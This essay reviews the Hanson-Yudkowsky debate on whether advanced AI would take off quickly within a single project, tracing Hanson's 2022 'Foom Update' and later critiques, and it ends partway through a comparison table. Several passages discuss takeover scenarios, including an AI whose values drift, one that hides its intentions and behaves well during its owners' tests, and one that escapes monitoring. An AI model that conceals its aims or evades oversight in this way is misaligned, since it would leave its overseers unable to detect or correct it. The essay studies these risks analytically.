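# Robin Hanson's 2022 "Foom Update": the 2008 AI takeoff debate after deep learning

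## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

The AI-foom debate is a long-running argument about whether advanced artificial intelligence would arrive through one project that suddenly leaves the rest of the world behind, or through a whole economy of projects that improve together. The main participants are Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued over several weeks of posts in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala.

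In May 2022, Hanson returned to the question in a short post, "Foom Update". He considered whether the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, should change his mind. Judging his answer requires knowing what he originally doubted.

### Fast growth, and where it happens

Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local increase in an AI's capability, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He expected the main cause to be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI gets better at designing AI and then uses the gain to improve itself again. He wrote that a foom that took two years would still support his argument.

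Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both expected it to speed up growth enormously. Hanson projected that the world economy would then double every week to every month. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson objected to the "local" part of his scenario, while most other critics objected to "fast". Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he read Yudkowsky as putting the chance above 10%.

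A hypothetical example shows why "local" matters so much. Suppose a project produces one hundred-thousandth of the world's output. If everyone else's output stayed constant, the project would need about 17 doublings to match it, since 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072. At one doubling a week, that would take about four months. Now suppose the entire economy, including the project, doubles every month. After 17 months the world produces about 131,000 times as much as before, far faster growth than any in history, but the project still produces one hundred-thousandth of the total. How quickly the project catches up depends on the gap between its growth rate and the rest of the world's. If it doubled weekly while the rest of the world doubled monthly, it would need about 22 weeks.

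Hanson made the same point at Jane Street when an audience member asked whether a faster jump in AI ability would be more likely to stay in one place. He said it would, other things equal, but that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson started from economic history, dividing the past into growth modes, long stretches of fairly steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He said in 2011 that growth became a hundred or more times faster with each of the last three. If the pattern held, another jump was perhaps due, and the switch would take a few years at most.

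He then asked how much the first movers had gained each time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. The first farmers gained less. By Hanson's figures, invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and locals who copied them supplied the rest. Western Europe started the industrial revolution, and Hanson estimated that its relative number of descendants grew by less than a factor of 2.5, though it gained more in wealth. A basement project that takes over the world would reverse this trend toward smaller gains for first movers, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more and more easily.

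Hanson knew this was thin data. He put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, and in 2013 he called it a useful but weak starting point. Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally that all the recent growth rates came from human brains running at the same speed, so a trend line through them could not be trusted once the thinkers changed. Hanson replied that economists had at least tested their concepts on many cases, while Yudkowsky had made up his own and tried them on very few.

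Hanson next considered lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. He read the literature on innovation as finding mostly small steps. Locomotives, for example, got faster and more efficient through a long run of minor changes. His favourite cautionary case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing about as clearly as anyone could, but he still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

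Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, its general design, from its content, the knowledge and skills it has accumulated, and he thought content mattered more. He compared minds to New York. A planner could list the city's design failings and build a better-designed city in the desert, but hardly anyone would move there, because a city's value lies in the countless particular things people do in it. He also drew on the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and went on to build Cyc, a huge store of hand-entered knowledge. By 2011 Hanson granted that Cyc still did not learn fast. He wrote that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

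If content matters most, a project working alone is at a disadvantage, because everyone else is accumulating content together. Hanson expected AI designs to converge as car designs had. Early builders try many incompatible approaches, then suppliers, repair shops and customers settle on standards, and an improvement made in one place becomes usable in others. A project that keeps its own unusual design gives up these benefits and would need an enormous private advantage to make up for them.

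Hanson also thought brain emulations, or "ems" (scanned human brains run as software), were more likely to come first than hand-written AI. He imagined dozens of groups trying to create one once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first success would attract huge investment, and because there are only so many ways to emulate a brain, the leader would be hardly more than a year ahead. It would then start selling despite the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible.

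Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, objected to this. He argued that the leading project could scan a few loyal experts and copy them by the million, creating a workforce more united in purpose than any cartel has ever been. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so loyal, and answered, roughly, that even twins fight. I don't think that refutes Shulman's objection, which is awkward because it requires no breakthrough in mind design.

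### Why Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay at home

Yudkowsky began by arguing that an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thought would improve the very thing that produces improvements. He thought this had never happened before, because humans invented writing and science with brains that stayed as evolution had left them. He compared the difference to investing in bonds. The total interest collected grows linearly if an investor spends it each year, but exponentially if the investor uses it to buy more bonds. In Sotala's notation, the first case has the form y = f(t), where progress depends only on time, and the second has the form dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on how much there is already.

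Such a loop can also stall. Eurisko modified its own rules for a while and then stopped finding useful changes. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows without outside help if it sets off slightly more. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to level off or to improve explosively, and thought it would take an unlikely coincidence for it to progress at a pace humans could comfortably follow.

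Yudkowsky gave the same answer about Engelbart. Suppose a team makes one of its tools 50% better. If that tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gains 2.5%, probably too little to set off the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%. Engelbart's tools helped people type and edit but didn't improve the brains that came up with the ideas. Hanson disagreed, replying that economies are full of things that speed each other up, and that diminishing returns usually keep the result to ordinary exponential growth. For a foom, he argued, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it.

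Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much better design could achieve. Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains have nearly the same areas as ours. The two lines separated only about five million years ago, yet humans run the planet. He took this as evidence that a modest change in design had made a vast difference, with no sign of diminishing returns along the way. In 2011 he guessed that building a mind would take about ten more deep insights, and probably not a hundred. Hanson argued that humans pulled ahead because they became able to pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated through culture. He thought humans had crossed one threshold, which was no reason to expect that one AI team could cross a whole series of others.

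They also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a human does, and said he would not fear Cyc in its existing form even if it ran on a computer the size of a moon. Hanson observed in 2011 that most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. People who later tried to score the debate have put a lot of emphasis on this remark.

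Yudkowsky argued that rivals would not simply copy the leader because AI systems of different designs would hardly be able to share what they had learned. Two programs that each learn what an apple is would store the concept differently, and a change to one program's code would not fit the other. Sharing also weakens the self-improvement loop. If a project makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% boost in its own productivity yields a 0.5% gain overall, while a project that does nearly everything itself keeps nearly the whole boost.

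This disagreement mattered a great deal to Yudkowsky. In his default case, the AI changes itself haphazardly, its aims shift along the way (value drift), and it then becomes capable enough to lock in whatever aims it then has. Anyone who wanted to influence those aims would have to do the work beforehand. If Hanson was right, there would be many systems and more time to notice and respond to problems.

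### How far the debate got

Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson estimated that the claim required an AI to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week to go from unimportant to stronger than the world. That is some sixty doublings, or one about every three hours. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and more after that. This timetable is less startling than the one Hanson was attacking, though the growth after the critical point is still local.

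By 2011 Hanson could reduce the disagreement to how big and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If they are large, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next sooner than all its rivals together, and then repeat the process. No team gets far ahead if the insights are small and numerous. The audience at their Jane Street debate favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.

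In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. Unlike earlier versions of its Go program, which had learned from human games, AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and played against itself. Within three days it had passed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side, because a fairly simple design had played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task and a mind with human breadth needs a great many tools, so a large gain in one narrow tool is weak evidence about how such a mind will come about. His reply is fair, but it leaves open how general a simple system would have to become before he counted it against his view.

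Hanson's views had changed little by September 2019, when the forecasting group AI Impacts interviewed him. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but saw nothing in it out of line with the previous 70 years of computing. He also argued that the case for preparing now depends on how lumpy progress is. If AI will arrive all at once, on average two centuries from now, each year carries about a 1-in-200 chance, which is high enough to justify preparing early, whereas if it comes in many small steps, people will see it coming.

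Hanson told AI Impacts that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that had made a large difference to a system's performance, particularly evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

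## What did Hanson argue in May 2022, and did his view change?

In *Foom Update*, published on 6 May 2022, Hanson wrote that foom still looked unlikely and that recent events had not made it look any likelier. He conceded that the architecture of the new deep learning systems seemed to have a substantial influence on how well they worked, but added that even this was not obviously out of line with earlier AI.

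### The argument of the post

Hanson began by arguing that people have usually worked out how to control the tools, machines, firms and nations they build to extend their reach after seeing concrete examples, because the methods depend on the details. Someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. Similarly, he argued, people should mostly wait for concrete versions of advanced artificial general intelligence (AAGI), his term for software with higher and broader abilities than an individual human brain, before working out how to control it. He thought starting earlier needed a special reason, and that the one people gave most often was foom, the possibility that a system goes from weak to unstoppable within weeks, before anyone can study an example.

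Hanson defined foom narrowly. In his scenario, a single computer system starts out weak and fully under its owners' control, though it can act in the world and has general values that drive its actions. Over days or weeks, it examines and modifies itself until it is far more capable than all the humans and other computers of its time combined. These modifications also change its values greatly and unpredictably.

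Each of these conditions makes foom in Hanson's sense less probable. To use invented numbers, someone might see a 20% chance that one project's AI overtakes everyone else, by any route and at any speed. If that happens, they might see an even chance that it takes weeks rather than a year or more, an even chance that the AI does the work instead of human engineers, and an even chance that its values shift a great deal on the way. The probability of foom in Hanson's sense would then be only 2.5%. Yudkowsky's case allowed for a foom of two years, so a reader could accept everything in Hanson's post and still think a local takeoff fairly likely.

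Hanson objected that far too many people treated foom as the default future, though he did not call it impossible or object to some people working on it. He linked to seven of his own posts against it, written between November 2008 and August 2017, and said that some people had urged him to reconsider because of recent progress.

Hanson accepted that recent AI progress was noteworthy. The new systems combined fairly simple architectures and basic algorithms with very large datasets and enormous numbers of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and they did impressively well on an impressively wide range of tasks. He named no systems, but OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was then almost two years old, and ChatGPT was more than six months away. He saw the progress more in demonstrations than in commercial use, and thought the systems were still far from taking over any substantial fraction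 of people's tasks.

Hanson gave the most weight to two observations, that the systems' values were simple and very separate from the rest of the system, and that the systems did almost nothing to examine or improve themselves. He did not elaborate, but the usual way of training a network suggests what he had in mind. Engineers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text or winning a game, write it as a short formula outside the network, and adjust the network until it scores well. When they wanted a better system in 2022, they designed and trained another one themselves.

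The remark about values is the weaker of the two. The formula specifies what the engineers rewarded, which may not be what the trained network aims at, if it aims at anything. Any such aim would be mixed in with everything else the network has learned.

Hanson added that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as a weak argument against a future in which one system is vastly ahead. It is weak because the size of a lead depends on the pace of progress, so a close race in a slow period is poor evidence that a race would stay close in a fast one. If a project is always three months ahead of its nearest rival and ability doubles once a year, the project is about 19% ahead. If ability doubles every week, the same three months make it about 8,000 times as capable as its rival.

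Hanson thought the features of current systems were only weak evidence about AAGI, because he believed it was still a long way off. He also thought they gave little indication of whether AAGI or brain emulations (ems) would come first.

### What Hanson left out

The post is too short to work as a review of Hanson's earlier forecasts. It doesn't mention Cyc, the project whose hand-entered knowledge he had placed hopes in in 2008. The systems of 2022 had instead absorbed their knowledge from huge collections of text and images. Hanson could have claimed part of this as a success for his emphasis on content, since those collections hold a great deal of it. But the source of the content and the simplicity of the designs that could absorb it were also surprises, which he didn't mention.

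He also gave no probability and didn't say what would have changed his mind. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he had at least named big, lumpy innovations as something that could. By 2022 he had seen a substantial effect from architecture and judged it ordinary, but he never explained how large an effect would have to be to count as extraordinary.

### How far the evidence should move anyone

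Bayes' rule offers a way to check Hanson's inference. It takes the probability someone gave a hypothesis before seeing some evidence, and adjusts it according to how strongly the hypothesis predicted that evidence. Let F stand for "foom is coming" and E for "the impressive systems of 2022 have simple, separate values and do not improve themselves". Then:

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / [P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | not F) × P(not F)]

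Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10% probability of foom and thinks the chance of seeing such systems is 0.8 if foom is coming and 0.9 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of foom is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.81), or about 9%.

The estimate hardly moves because the evidence was about equally likely under both hypotheses. Even someone who firmly believes in foom expects a long period in which AI systems cannot improve themselves, since the process begins only when a system becomes good enough at designing AI. To cut the estimate from 10% to 1%, the evidence would have to be eleven times as likely without foom as with it.

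Hanson was right that the absence of self-improvement gave him no reason to raise his estimate, and right to call the evidence weak. His choice of evidence is easier to dispute. He should also have counted how many different things simple designs had turned out to do with enough data and computing power, since that was why people had asked him to reconsider.

Suppose someone thinks the discovery was twice as likely if foom is coming (0.6) as if it is not (0.3), and treats it as independent of the other evidence under either hypothesis. The estimate then rises from 10% to about 16%. Someone who thinks the models' need for enormous datasets shows that content matters most might swap the two figures, which would put the estimate just under 5%. Hanson's verdict, given in a single sentence, that the influence of architecture was nothing unusual amounts to setting the two figures equal, which leaves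 the estimate at 9%.

### Why not wait?

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published in June 2022, Hanson explained more of the thinking behind the post. He said the conversation about AI risk had become much larger and that the people in it seemed to have stopped engaging with him years ago. He admitted he had read only a small fraction of what they had written since, and asked them to show him what he was missing.

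Hanson started from a future in which AI develops like energy or transport, with many competing suppliers selling systems of similar ability at similar prices. Abilities grow gradually, the systems displace people one task at a time, and people mostly deal with problems as they appear. He put AI's contribution to the economy at less than 5% and thought it had a long way to go.

In such a world, AIs would help and harm people mostly through familiar roles such as employer, supplier or soldier, and competition would limit the harm as it does now. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, Hanson argued, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do much more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But firms and armies already face the danger of coups by their human managers, and he saw no reason to fear an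 AI coup in someone else's firm more than a human one. Where a failure could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes, he thought liability insurance would be enough.

All this assumes that no AI gets far ahead of the others, so Hanson returned to lumpiness. Progress in a narrow technology often comes in jumps, he wrote, but the jumps average out over a broad category. "Mental tasks" is a broader category than energy or transport, so a breakthrough that transformed all mental tasks at once would have to be bigger than any that transformed energy or transport.

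Statistical reasoning supports his view if the parts of the category advance independently. If a category has 100 equally important, independent parts, and progress in each varies from year to year by the same typical amount, the average varies by only a tenth as much. But if one discovery improves many parts together, the jumps no longer cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two parts, the average varies by about 70% as much as a single part. The systems Hanson had described a month earlier performed well on a wide range of tasks with simple, general methods, which is some reason to doubt that the parts are independent.

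Hanson also questioned people who rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still wanted to work on AI control right away. If AI isn't unusually lumpy, he asked, why is early work especially valuable? He thought money invested now would pay for more research later, when people knew what they were trying to control. He also considered the fear that AI would speed up changes in culture and values until the world lost what made it stable. He saw this as a worry about change in general, and thought people who held it should try to slow all large changes instead of concentrating on AI.

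### After ChatGPT

Hanson returned to the subject on 3 March 2023, prompted by the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release, in a post called "AI Risk, Again". He still expected enormous change eventually. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition lasting roughly a decade some time in the next few centuries. Afterwards, it may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thought the most likely cause was AI, possibly in the form of ems. In 2008 he had expected the transition to take a few years at most, so his forecast had become, if anything, more gradual.

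Hanson then listed what foom would require. One small venture has to find an extremely potent innovation and keep everyone else from using it while its system grows. The system has to become far smarter in almost every important area and manage its own enormous internal organisation. It must be an agent with its own plans and goals. Its behaviour must also end up almost unrelated to what its owners wanted, even though they tested it well, either because the change happens too fast for them to catch or because the system hides its intentions. Hanson thought this was logically possible but very far from anything in past experience, and especially unlike the new chatbots.

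Hanson granted that the arrival of humans, farming and industry probably each came from a single underlying innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in human history, and each time large parts of the world took off together. His argument therefore depends mostly on whether gains spread, since he accepted that one innovation can be big enough to change the world's growth rate. The arrival of humans fits the pattern of shared growth less well, because early humans displaced nearly all their rivals, though over far longer than a few weeks.

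Hanson's optimism about control also depended on the gains being spread widely. He measured control problems by the "rents" that leaders of organisations take from their positions at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He thought these might be two or four times as large with AIs in charge, but that people could tolerate this and still grow richer. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humans as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world. This reassurance doesn't apply to a foom, in which one venture becomes larger than the rest of the world combined.

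On 7 March he added a note about models that, like ChatGPT, learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Some people expected such models to match or exceed human performance with enough data and hardware, and to cover many kinds of behaviour once some tokens stood for actions. Hanson replied that this would not be enough for a rapid foom. He said that even to attempt one, a system would need to be very good at designing and testing alternative system architectures, and that it might still fail. This condition is more useful for checking his view later than anything in "Foom Update", because researchers can measure that ability.

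Later that month, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), Hanania asked him how likely it was that Yudkowsky was completely right and disaster would come in the near future. Hanson answered "less than 1%". When Hanania asked whether it was less than 0.1%, Hanson moved on to timing and said he was even more confident that the time to work on such a problem had not yet come. In 2008 he had also put the chance of a sudden takeover by a hand-coded AI below 1%. The two answers don't show whether his estimate changed, because the questions differ and each answer gives only an upper limit. His estimate could have risen from 0.2% to 0.6%, for example, and still been below 1% both times.

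Much of the interview with Hanania concerned why a clever machine could not become more intelligent just by thinking. Hanson drew on an idea from Lenat, the founder of Cyc, which suggests he had kept Lenat's view of knowledge even though Cyc had disappointed. In this view, knowledge forms a hierarchy from general to specific. A fact about energy applies more widely than one about coal, and a fact about coal more widely than one about the pipes of a single power plant. Each general fact is worth more, but most useful knowledge is quite specific. A discovery that made a system better at everything would have to be near the top of the hierarchy, where discoveries are rare.

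Specific knowledge also takes time to collect. Hanson pointed out that AI had done best where data was plentiful, as in games, simulated biochemistry and text from the internet. Most firms that tried to use AI found they had too little data. To gain power in the world, a system would have to learn from people who already knew how things worked or try things out for itself, and real-world results come slowly. He argued that doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily double economic growth, so doubling their speed would not double it either. This argument is good for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers, although they still take time and computing power.

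Hanson was least convincing on whether a system might conceal its plans. He imagined an AI that schedules cabs while secretly waiting to take over the world, and asked where all this code could be stored without the programmers knowing. His question would be hard to answer for an ordinary program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in an enormous number of parameters, which programmers cannot read the way they read code. They can test how the network behaves, which was Hanson's other safeguard, but a system that hides its intentions might behave well during the tests.

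Hanson did not see ChatGPT as a sign that human-level AI was near. He told Hanania that it was "just not close" to doing most of what a human mind can do. He said that roughly every thirty years since at least the 1930s, new demonstrations had persuaded people that machines were about to take over. He had been persuaded himself in the early 1980s, when he read news stories about AI and left graduate school to work on it in Silicon Valley. This history is a fair reason for caution, but three or so earlier false alarms are a small sample.

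### What he has said since

Hanson told Hanania that artificial descendants, built in factories from explicit designs, would replace humans "relatively soon", and that competition would probably give them values different from ours. He had never claimed that humans would stay in charge forever, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how they would be replaced. He expected many competing creatures to change over time, and didn't think a single system had to seize power in a week.

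This theme is prominent in his later work. The essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* quotes his suggestion that people disagree about AI risk mainly because some "other" the AIs more, treating them as alien rivals because they are different. In a podcast with the research firm Info-Tech, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he argued that people should think of AIs as their descendants. He also discussed AI and large language models with the interview series Closer To Truth in April 2025.

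By autumn 2026 Hanson was writing mostly about morality and cultural drift, the worry he had set aside in June 2022 because it was about change in general. Of the twelve posts he published on *Overcoming Bias* between 18 September and 26 October, only "Don't Other AIs" has AI in its title. Foom is not the stated subject of any of these later interviews or posts, so the figure of less than 1% from March 2023 should not be treated as his current estimate.

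## What did critics reply, and who had predicted better?

Few commenters on "Foom Update" defended foom as Hanson had defined it. Most critics argued that he had picked the wrong danger, or that AI could improve itself or become dangerous without meeting his conditions.

### Replies to the post

One commenter called it misleading to treat value drift as the main worry. The commenter expected that most people who fear foom are more afraid of mistakes in a system's initial values, or in its rules for generating values. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied that "value drift" was a good name for values that work well in familiar situations and turn deadly once the system is much more capable. He added that if many people used the system, they would usually get plenty of warnings as it gradually improved.

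The objection still matters because the two failures need different precautions. Owners have to prevent a system's values from changing over time, but doing so doesn't make the system any safer if its values were wrong from the start. Hanson's reply also assumes gradual improvement, which a foom would rule out.

Another reader asked whether language models that write better code were already a step towards recursive self-improvement. They were, though the step may have been small. If coding takes a fifth of the time in an AI project and a model halves that time, the project needs 90% of the original time, a speed-up of about 11%. Even instant coding would speed it up by only 25%.

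A similar comment proposed the name "HAFOOM", for human-assisted foom. Ready-made components and easier testing were letting people try out new designs faster, so AI technology was already helping people improve AI. Hanson's definition excludes this, however fast the progress, because it requires the system to modify itself.

One commenter cited corporations as self-improving systems that had long outperformed individual humans. A sceptic replied that firms had grown because the whole economy had, and that economists find large, lasting differences in productivity between firms doing comparable work. This reply supports Hanson's view of self-improvement, but the lasting differences count against his view that gains spread, because they should shrink if firms could easily copy good methods.

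The most sweeping objection came from a commenter who argued that foom had never been relevant. The commenter wrote that any reasonably intelligent agent that can copy itself, needs no sleep and has no moral constraints will kill almost everybody if it pursues a badly specified goal. That conclusion is hasty, because copies need hardware and other people would have capable AIs too. Still, Hanson had treated foom as the usual reason for working on control early, so the doubts about foom in his post don't answer someone with a different reason. He came closer to answering in June 2022, when he argued that competition and liability would contain such failures.

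Hanson also had supporters. The commenter who raised the point about values agreed that foom was not too likely, and suggested that Yudkowsky was waiting for researchers to discover a "core of general intelligence" that they had already partly built. Another saw no progress on slow, deliberate reasoning, and so no reason to expect human-level AI any sooner. That complaint was reasonable in 2022, but later reasoning models have made it outdated.

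### Yudkowsky's own revision

Yudkowsky had begun revising his argument years earlier. Engineers had improved and simplified the design of Go programs, which went in about two years from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, concluded that something resembling foom didn't need self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

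In 2021 Yudkowsky extended this to language models. He said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He claimed that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist, because Hanson thought AI would need separate training for many different domains. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that engineers might scale a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without any of the self-improvement he had once thought necessary, and that the world might stay at that level for a while before a foom began.

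Yudkowsky made a further concession when he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether GPT-3 supported Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a smoother takeoff. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence in favor of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose view he thought was close to Christiano's.

Yudkowsky placed the debate on a line running from Hanson's position to his own, with reality beyond his end. One critic found this misleading and thought deep learning had mostly moved off that line, contradicting both men. The critic's view seems closer to the truth, because simple designs generalised better than either man had argued, but they did so with enormous amounts of data and hardware, whose importance Yudkowsky had played down.

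In his 2017 reply about Go, Hanson wrote that the best evidence on whether a broad, powerful system needs complexity is how complex such systems turn out to be. Language models are broad, and programmers can describe their architecture briefly, which favours Yudkowsky. But a trained model also contains billions of learned parameters, which Hanson could call content. This evidence doesn't settle the matter unless Hanson says which kind of complexity he meant.

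### Does self-improvement still matter?

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to people who thought the institute had spent too long on recursive self-improvement. He said the argument was meant for people who doubted that AI could far surpass humans, or who expected growth to continue as usual once it did. Self-improvement, he said, was one clear way AI could surpass them. He wrote that it had since become plausible that humans would "fumble their way" to an AI capable of drastic things, such as designing dangerous nanotechnology, before the AI understood its own workings well enough to improve them.

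A commenter objected that this made self-improvement sound too much like a debating point. In 2006 the institute, under its earlier name, was asking on its website for money to build a self-improving AI.

Christiano objected that Hanson had never denied that AI would eventually improve itself. In his book on brain emulations, as Christiano recalled it, Hanson had speculated that a few years after the first emulation, AI systems might double their own productivity within weeks. Hanson claimed that other drastic changes would come first. Christiano expected AI to become good at AI research at about the same time as it became good at other skilled work. He saw code-writing models as early evidence of this, since they learned to program with much the same tools and style as humans.

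Christiano also doubted that much depended on the threshold in Yudkowsky's uranium comparison, where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. Even weak systems can pass it, he said, so the interesting question is how long each round of improvement takes. If each improvement leads to 1.1 more on average, the tenth round produces about 2.6 times as many improvements as the starting round. Getting there takes ten years if each round lasts a year, but only ten days if each lasts a day.

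Soares replied that he and Yudkowsky had probably mixed up the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. He still expected sudden jumps. He also thought that it mattered which drastic change came first and that events so far had counted against Hanson's view as he understood it.

Another commenter, DragonGod, argued that self-improvement leads to foom only if each round of investment in thinking brings larger returns than the last. In a simple model of this, ability y starts at 1 and grows according to dy/dt = y^a. After 0.9 units of time, ability reaches about 2.1 if a is 0.5, about 2.5 if a is 1, and 10 if a is 2. In the last case, it grows without limit as the time approaches 1. DragonGod's condition is a little too strict, since ordinary exponential growth would also be enough if one project doubled every day and its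 rivals didn't. Nobody in the exchange had a measured value for a or for the length of a unit of time.

### Would the trends give a warning?

Liron Shapira, who later started a podcast of debates about AI risk, replied to Hanson's March 2023 post, "AI Risk, Again", in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He criticized the use of past growth rates to predict the next transition, asking whether anyone would forecast the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York from how long earlier economic transitions had taken. He argued that people would start with what the bomb does. They might then mention the trend if it happened to resemble their answer, but they would not have used it to reach that answer.

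Hanson replied that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating rates and had only appealed to uncertainty. He also said the argument was circular. A single AI becomes vastly more intelligent than its rivals only after a foom, so that intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early stages.

The second reply is strong, but another commenter offered an explanation that didn't need superintelligence. Companies had no agreed measure of dangerous abilities and no mechanism to stop a training run when a model reached them. Even a careful company might carry on because a competitor was close behind. Shapira answered that simple designs for very powerful planners must exist and asked why the path to one should be long. This doesn't estimate a rate either, and neither man had anything for AI comparable to physicists' calculations of what a bomb does.

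Hanson and Shapira debated for about two hours on Shapira's podcast in 2024. Hanson thought AI with human-level general ability might take another century. He judged progress mainly by how many jobs AI was taking over, and expected people to have time to adjust once that number started climbing quickly. Shapira preferred to look at how many kinds of tasks AI could do and how well. Self-driving cars, for instance, had become much better at handling unusual situations but had replaced few drivers.

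Shapira compared humans to tigers at the start of the industrial revolution. A tiger that understood the growth figures would have had a few decades to react, but its species needed hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. The comparison is exaggerated, because people can change laws or switch off machines much faster than tigers can evolve. But the warning time could still be short. If AI does 1% of all jobs and its share doubles every year, it reaches 100% in a little under seven years. If the share doubles every month, it takes less than seven months, and governments would see only a few rounds of statistics.

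Job figures have a more basic weakness as a warning of foom. They measure how far AI has spread through the economy, but a local takeoff would happen inside one project. A company that kept its best system for its own research might replace few workers elsewhere while its lead grew. Hanson's measure is therefore useful for tracking the gradual change he expects, but poor at detecting the local takeoff he doubts. Shapira's measure would probably change sooner, though he didn't say what level should cause alarm.

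Hanson repeated his earlier case for waiting and appealed to competition between many AIs. Shapira answered that this assumed away the large gap in intelligence they were arguing about.

They also disagreed about how to combine probabilities. Shapira counted seven assumptions in Hanson's account of a foom disaster. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is about 0.8%, close to Hanson's figure of less than 1%. Shapira objected that they are not independent, because an AI that has improved a thousandfold and doesn't share its owners' aims is more likely to have escaped their monitoring. If the first two assumptions have a 50% chance each, and each of the other five has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all seven is about 15%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show that dependence between the assumptions can matter more than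 how many there are.

### Who had predicted better?

By late 2021 Yudkowsky was claiming that events had supported his views more than Hanson's. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel disagreed in a post of 19 June 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, and collected Yudkowsky predictions that he considered overconfident.

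One of them was Yudkowsky's picture of a small team that finds some deep insights, goes into a basement and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought this reflected the AI of its time, when progress seemed to depend more on clever code than on training. He also found the arguments for it weak. Yudkowsky had noted, for example, that a human genome fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel answered that even if a short program is enough for a human-level mind, producing that mind might still take enormous computing power.

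Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. In later reflections, he explained that he had used the ones that came to mind after reading old posts and mailing lists. He would also have narrowed his claim about takeoff to say that the arguments of the early and mid-2000s had too many gaps to justify high confidence in a fast one. One critic replied that a mixed record comes with being early with big ideas, and that Garfinkel's method favours people who never say anything bold. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's originality but a weaker defence of his probability estimates.

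In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, tried to assess the debate more even-handedly by searching its roughly 700 collected pages for predictions that later events had tested. 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| | Garfinkel, 2022 | 1a3orn, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Selected examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence | Testable predictions from one book, by both men |
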